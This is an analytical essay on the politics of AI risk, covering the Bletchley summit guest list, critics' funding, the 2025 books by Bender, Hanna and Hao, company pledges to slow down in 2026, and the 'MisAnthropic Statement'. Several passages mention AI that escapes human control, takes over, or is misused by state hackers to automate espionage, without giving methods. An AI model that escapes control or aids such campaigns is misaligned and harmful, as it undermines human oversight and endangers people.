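Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit was the clearest example of existential risk entering international policy, so it is a good case for examining who chose the subject and who attended.

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named two priorities: misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, but that other international bodies and national governments could deal with these better. They limited the summit to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, also mentioned the venue's small size.

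Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that it was "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes the letter at length. Its signatories complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the meeting was "overly focused on speculation" about systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They gave examples of what they would have discussed instead: employers who let an algorithm fire people, lenders who judge applicants by postcode, and police forces that use discredited software to predict crime.

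The campaign group Connected by Data organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 5.5 million British workers. Amnesty International signed it, as did the main American, European and international union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also reports that Sunak said on 26 October that extinction was not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that governments should prepare because the consequences would be so serious. He would not hurry to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

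The official guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) supports some of the complaint. It includes 27 foreign governments, 7 international organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 universities and civil-society groups, but no trade unions. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States. Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute also attended.

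The government also invited several of the best-known public-interest critics: the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. AI Now and Mozilla had signed the letter. On the second day, AI Now's director, Amba Kak, warned ministers and company heads that "a handful of private actors" might tighten their hold on the economy (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). The letter's description of civil society's role as "selective and limited" is therefore fairer than the claim by some of its organisers that the government had excluded critical voices.

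The government had a sensible reason to keep the agenda narrow, since a two-day meeting about everything rarely achieves much. But leaving present harms to other forums only works if those forums act, and Britain's plan for AI at the time was to let existing regulators apply general principles, without a new law. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit’s day one agenda revealed* (2023) also lists broader topics, including elections, social trust and global inequality, and it is hard to see why a discussion of inequality should include Palantir but not the TUC. The government also held four official events before the summit to hear from more people, and chose the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association, as partners.

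At the summit, 28 governments signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Critics who suspected that companies would rather discuss distant dangers than accept immediate rules could fairly point to this. But Sunak's government also put £100 million into a team that tests models. Before the team existed, as Sunak said, only the companies that made these models were testing their safety. The team grew into the AI Security Institute, which checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos in 2026.

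The guest lists changed at later summits. The Seoul meeting in May 2024 was smaller than the first. It had an online session for national leaders and company heads, then a day for ministers, companies, and some academics and civil-society groups. France invited more than a thousand people to Paris in February 2025, including artists and campaigners, and gave much more time to jobs, investment and the public interest. This time Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", because he thought it had neglected the dangers of advanced AI. India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was larger still and included a public exhibition.

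### The critics' own interests

The argument that money is a reason to doubt people who warn of extinction also applies to some of those who don't. Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he accused its rivals of regulatory capture, and he now runs his own company, which is developing an alternative to language models. His belief that language models are a dead end now gives investors a reason to fund him, though he held it long before the company existed.

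Andrew Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, and strict licensing could have hurt many of them. In April 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, one of the companies most associated with the warnings he dislikes. He now has financial interests on both sides of the debate.

Public-interest critics depend on donors too. Gebru started DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur, less than a third of what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla still criticises large technology companies, but critics would surely mention such an arrangement if the Center for AI Safety had one.

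On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten philanthropies had pledged $200 million for work on present harms. In the same speech, she asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts off his health care. Her speech is hard to reconcile with the claim that one network had captured the attention of governments. The pledge was also on roughly the same scale as the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had already spent.

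Some of that money also came from technology fortunes. The pledge was joined by foundations or networks connected with Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and David Packard, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. The Packard foundation also gave Horizon $75,000 in 2024, according to Grantable. Having ten donors rather than one does favour the critics, because ten are less likely to all have the same blind spot, and a group that offends one donor can apply to another.

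Drug trials funded by manufacturers report favourable results more often than independent ones do. Doctors respond by looking harder at how the company chose the patients, what it measured and whether it left out trials that went badly, rather than assuming the drugs fail. A financial interest in the AI debate is likewise a reason to look for missing evidence, but LeCun's argument about accumulating errors should be judged by how language models behave, whoever employs him. Even *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, calls the case against longtermism's rich backers correct as far as it goes but "desperately incomplete".

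Funding matters more when outsiders can't check the advice. Anyone can look for mistakes in LeCun's posts or Bengio's FAQ, but few people can check what a fellow tells a senator in private, so the public has a stronger claim to know who pays the fellow's salary.

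## How critics and existential-risk advocates regrouped after 2023

In July 2023, six weeks after the extinction statement, the scholars Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in the journal *Science* that the quarrel rested on too narrow an idea of safety. Lazar had questioned whether extinction was an urgent priority, and Nelson, a sociologist, had run the White House science office for part of 2022. According to *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on its design, and no single group of experts, certainly not technologists alone, should decide which harms count or whose values a system should follow. For example, software that a government orders to detect benefit fraud could do exactly what officials asked but cut off thousands of honest claimants. Those claimants would hardly call the software safe,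 even if an engineer could say it was under control.

This wider definition lets people work together without agreeing about the risk of extinction. But it doesn't help a funder with one grant choose between studying welfare-benefits software and studying runaway AI, and much of the dispute had been about such choices.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned whether present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. *Two types of AI existential risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls a risk "decisive" if the catastrophe would be one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An "accumulative" risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of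 rights. For instance, years of fake videos might leave people unwilling to believe official warnings when someone later uses AI to shut down the power grid.

Yoshua Bengio's chain of probabilities shows how the two kinds of harm could be connected. His last term, D, is the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe once someone has released a dangerous system. With the illustrative numbers given earlier, D was 90 per cent and the overall risk was 1.8 per cent. If present harms weakened those defences and D fell to 80 per cent, the risk would double to 3.6 per cent. On this view, a regulator who reduces fake news also slightly reduces the risk of extinction.

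But harms don't always accumulate. Societies repair some damage, and a scandal over biased software may lead to a law that makes the next system better. Unless someone can say in advance which harms build on each other, almost any grievance could count as an existential risk. The two kinds of risk also need different remedies. A government might try to prevent a sudden takeover by monitoring the few companies with the largest computers, while gradual decline would require work from dozens of agencies.

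### How far apart the two fields remained

*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the fields, which would therefore drift further apart if a few people stopped working across both.

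Chance alone could account for much of the 80 per cent figure. If researchers in the two fields chose collaborators at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within one field if the fields were the same size, and 68 per cent would if one were four times as large as the other (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Researchers also tend to write with people in the same department, so the split is not a measure of hostility.

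The fields overlap more in subject than in authorship. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed several hundred peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found a good deal of work on ordinary problems, such as systems that fail on unfamiliar data or make decisions nobody can explain. Much of this work would be useful to someone who studies biased hospital software.

Some AI company employees found more practical common ground. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They cited inequality and misinformation as risks, as well as extinction. They wanted companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism and to stop punishing people who speak up. People could support these demands whatever they thought about superintelligence, and Timnit Gebru would have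 benefited from such protection at Google in 2020. California's SB 53 later included whistleblower protections.

### The public-interest case in 2025

Many public-interest critics did not want to merge the two agendas. In 2025 they published two books and a long report in which they went beyond asking for better rules and questioned whether the industry should keep growing.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) treats "artificial intelligence" as a sales term for a collection of unrelated tools, from chatbots to face recognition. Bender and Hanna think that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both make the mistake of accepting the companies' account of how powerful it is. They advise readers to ask what a system automates, who benefits and how it was tested. They also recommend refusing to use such systems, mocking them, joining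 unions and passing stronger laws on data and transparency.

Their questions are useful to anyone whose employer has just bought a chatbot. The word "con" has held up less well. It suggests a product that doesn't work, but by late 2026 language models had proved major theorems and found serious flaws in widely used software. A product can still harm people if it works, and it may take more of their jobs because it does.

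Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed around 260 people for *Empire of AI* (2025), compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires. Hao argues that they take other people's data, land and water, pay people in poor countries very little to clean up the results, and justify all this with a mission to benefit humanity. She reported from Kenya, where people filtered violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and from Chile, where residents opposed a Google data centre. In her account of OpenAI, the employees who feared AI and those who wanted to develop it faster were rivals, but both groups believed they were building something of supreme importance.

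In late 2025 Hao acknowledged that she had overstated the Chilean data centre's planned water use, relative to that of local people, by a factor of about a thousand, apparently because of a mix-up between litres and cubic metres. The error matters because water was one of the resources in her comparison, but it doesn't affect her reporting on workers. As an alternative to huge general models, Hao describes a small speech-recognition system that a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand built with its community's consent.

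In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute argued that it was better to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power was good for society than whether ChatGPT was useful. It said that companies often use AI on people who never chose it, such as tenants, patients and warehouse workers. It recommended that workers organise and that campaigners connect AI to issues people already care about, such as wages and electricity bills. It also called for a "zero-trust" policy, under which governments would require companies to prove that their products were safe rather than rely on their promises.

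Someone who fears extinction could support most of that last proposal. A rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release would cover both a landlord's screening software and a model that might escape control. *The AI Con* offers less common ground, because Bender and Hanna regard the danger of a model escaping control as imaginary.

Critics also continued to complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that such talk persuades people to accept those harms in order to avoid an apocalypse. By his account, Meredith Whittaker told a conference in Lisbon that month that AI was already killing people through things such as unemployment and surveillance. Yann LeCun repeated his charge of regulatory capture the same month. After Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to automate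 much of a spying campaign, Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation, and LeCun replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

### The superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human declaration

Campaigns over particular laws meanwhile produced new alliances. The actors' union and people worried about extinction had both supported SB 1047, and child-safety campaigners joined them in opposing the ban on state AI laws. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to build a broader coalition with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

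The condition about public support was close to what Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan had asked for in 2023. But a prohibition fits badly with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's later work, which opposed keeping powerful AI in a few hands. If superintelligence is a fantasy, as some critics think, the prohibition would ban nothing that companies are doing.

The heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not sign the October 2025 superintelligence statement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the signatories included six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them from the companies' leadership, and nobody at Meta or xAI. Zhang Peng of the Chinese company z.AI was the only chief executive of the eight companies it checked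 who had signed.

This supports Fortune's suspicion in 2023 that executives liked the extinction statement partly because it committed them to nothing. But an executive who fears superintelligence might refuse to sign because they expect a ban to fail.

In March 2026 another coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which called for keeping people in charge of AI. Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Future of Life Institute also joined, along with Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute had attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, while the unions had signed a letter of protest.

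A teacher worried about chatbots in class and a researcher worried about extinction can both accept the goal of keeping people in charge, but the goal is vague enough to hide disagreements. The teacher may be content with a ban in schools, while the researcher may care little about that if companies keep training larger models.

### September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), the post drew more than 110 million views and a front-page story in the Wall Street Journal.

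Anthropic said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or add protections, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Anthropic had loosened that policy in February. In the 2023 version, it promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026). Under the new version, it no longer had to keep that promise if it lacked a clear lead over its competitors.

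On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Yahoo News reported that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

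The idea had support inside the companies before Coxon left. By late July, more than 1,100 people, including Amodei, had signed a public statement about pacing AI development. Most of them were employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

President Trump was not persuaded and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that agreeing to slow down is easier than doing it. A company that delays a model loses customers to any rival that doesn't, and it can't easily see what its rivals are training. The pause letter's signatories had asked for a halt that outsiders could verify, but outsiders can't verify a slowdown from a post on X.

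In 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that executives who really feared their own technology would stop building it. Amodei's essay contains an answer. He thought that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he described Anthropic's approach as "a middle way". His answer is coherent, but it leaves the company to judge which pace is too fast.

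### The replies, compared with those of 2023

Much of the criticism that followed resembled the replies to the extinction statement. Two days after Amodei's essay, Natasha Lennard, a columnist for The Intercept, published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), which called existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms people already knew about. She recalled the 2023 statement and thought both episodes had a religious flavour, with humanity approaching a threshold beyond which lay destruction or salvation. She did not try to settle whether the executives meant their warnings, which she thought were convenient for them either way.

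In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) wrote that no evidence suggests software is about to gain human awareness and kill everyone. Whittaker had made a similar argument about consciousness in answer to Hinton in 2023. Bode's reply has the same weakness, since Coxon's post was about what machines might do, not whether they are aware of doing it.

Bode took several other dangers seriously, though. He expected criminals or hostile governments to use AI agents to make biological weapons or attack a power grid, and he thought automated hacking had "turned a frightening new corner". Officials had made this kind of misuse one of the two priorities of the Bletchley summit, which many public-interest critics considered too speculative. Bode, a scathing critic of the "doomsday panic", therefore accepted about half of that summit's agenda by 2026.

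In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect that October, the science writer Philip Ball asked who had made these people the experts. He found it strange that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a political crisis, and quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks journalists and politicians have few ways to question technologists, and that the industry has exploited this to set the terms of debate.

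Ball has a point about the interview, since a presenter who hears such a number should ask where it comes from. But he then argues that the real objection to the warnings is to their framing, not the probabilities. If the chance of extinction really were 10 per cent, it would be an emergency however the industry framed it. Ball also says the industry imposed the story, yet his own examples of earlier warnings include those of Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

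Data centres featured more in these replies than they had in 2023. Bender and her co-authors had written about the energy that language models use, but by 2026 people in many American towns were fighting the construction of particular data centres. Lennard found it suspicious that executives were talking about extinction just as opposition to data centres was growing on both the left and the right and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

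The timing is weak evidence of a plan, because an executive who wanted neighbours to accept a data centre would be unwise to tell them that AI might kill everyone. Karpf, who doesn't believe in the extinction scenario, told readers to treat the warnings as one more argument for halting data-centre construction. Blocking a data centre spares a town the noise and pollution and also makes it harder to train a larger model, so residents and people who fear superintelligence can work together without settling their disagreement.

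War also became more prominent in the criticism. Whittaker had organised against Google's military work in 2018, but the best-known replies to the extinction statement were mostly about bias, labour and stolen data. Lennard focused on military AI, arguing that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook AI "war machines". She named Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, alongside Musk. Military AI makes it hard to separate present harms from existential risk, because an army may give a machine both weapons and some freedom to act.

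Critics also had a more specific target than in 2023, because executives were now promising to restrain themselves. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, argued that letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it was a more immediate danger than the machines. He accepted that the technology was improving and that some dangerous events had occurred. But he noted that the companies were probably losing money and faced cheaper Chinese competitors, which would give them a reason to welcome an agreed slowdown. A pact among rivals to hold back new products might make AI safer, but it might also be the kind of agreement that competition law is meant to prevent.

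Stoller's claim that executives had "engineered" the panic is less convincing. Coxon was not an executive and had accused both his employers of acting irresponsibly. Altman then said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares at that moment, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to raise their price. Anthropic, though, went ahead with its sale.

Critics who wanted public rules instead of company promises also didn't trust the American government to write them. Bode thought the country's public-interest regulators no longer functioned, and complained that journalists covering the panic hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. Karpf would have favoured strong federal regulation under a President Harris but expected nothing sensible from the Trump administration. Bender, Gebru and Whittaker had called for regulation in 2023, when Washington seemed willing to consider it. Three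 years later, Karpf thought it more realistic to block a building permit than to pass a law.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They made several accusations:

- Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, but races to build it first.
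- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".
- It is trying to amass power in the name of the greater good.

The center had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who still ran the center, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger of a company that believes its own dominance serves the greater good. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source software advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

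A signature doesn't show which accusation persuaded someone, but the earlier positions of the first 90 or so signatories suggest quite different reasons.

| Signatories | Earlier position or work | Accusation that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Holly Elmore | Want to stop the race to superintelligence | Racing to build self-improving AI |
| Émile Torres, Gary Marcus | Think companies exploit exaggerated claims about AI | Using safety as a brand |
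| Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models | Promotes open-source AI | Lobbying for self-serving rules |
| Guillaume Verdon, George Hotz | Want fast development with few restrictions | Lobbying for self-serving rules |
| Rumman Chowdhury, Lawrence Lessig | Work on accountability and on institutional corruption | Amassing power |

Some of these names would have looked very odd together in 2023. Torres had traced the ideas of people like Soares back to eugenics. Huw Price, who had attacked *Nature* for dismissing the risk of extinction, signed the same text as the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had said that people could avoid doomsday computers by simply not building them.

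The careful wording helped. The signatories wrote that Anthropic "warns" that AI might escape control and is building the technology anyway. They did not assert the risk themselves, so someone who thinks the warning is nonsense can still object to the company's conduct. "Self-serving regulation" can also be read in more than one way. Wolf or Verdon could take it to mean strict rules that hurt smaller developers, while the center itself accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, which is nearly the opposite complaint.

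Several of the best-known people in the 2023 debate, including Whittaker, Gebru, Bender, Narayanan, LeCun and Andrew Ng, were not on the launch list. The coalition included people from every camp, but not the leading public-interest critics or skeptical researchers. Some signatories had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded its competitor xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety.

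The first accusation is hard to deny. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and, according to the center, also presented self-improving AI as a core advantage. Amodei justifies joining the race by arguing that a careful company should be among the leaders.

The accusation about safety pledges is mostly right too, since the company did drop its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals were doing. But "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the change in a blog post and the press covered it widely. Public-interest critics were also less sorry to see the pledge go. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, said the policy had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing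 competition in sector*, she called the change the end of a "veneer of safety" that had helped Anthropic sell itself.

The record on lobbying is mixed. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 before giving it cautious support, but it also endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and did not contain everything it wanted. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company's opening offer to Congress shows what it would settle for, and he thought the terms of this one were poor.

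One could also object that the signatories chose the wrong company. OpenAI, Google and xAI were all trying to build similar systems, and Anthropic had supported more safety legislation than those companies had. If the company that talks most about danger attracts the most criticism, others may decide to say less. The signatories chose Anthropic because, in their view, it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise objects to the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct.

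The break was painful because Anthropic had recruited many of its first employees from the AI safety community. On 19 November, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Public-interest critics had long treated Anthropic and the safety community as a single interest, a view that had become much harder to defend.

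Defending Anthropic's general approach, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety". The idea was that Anthropic would show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and competitors would try to match it. Before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said.

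Investors had just put more than $81 billion into Anthropic, and they may want a say in its decisions. A separate trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, which is meant to protect its mission from shareholders. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and have a majority of shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a risky model. Each founder held shares worth more than $20 billion at the time, and the staff together held about $232 billion.
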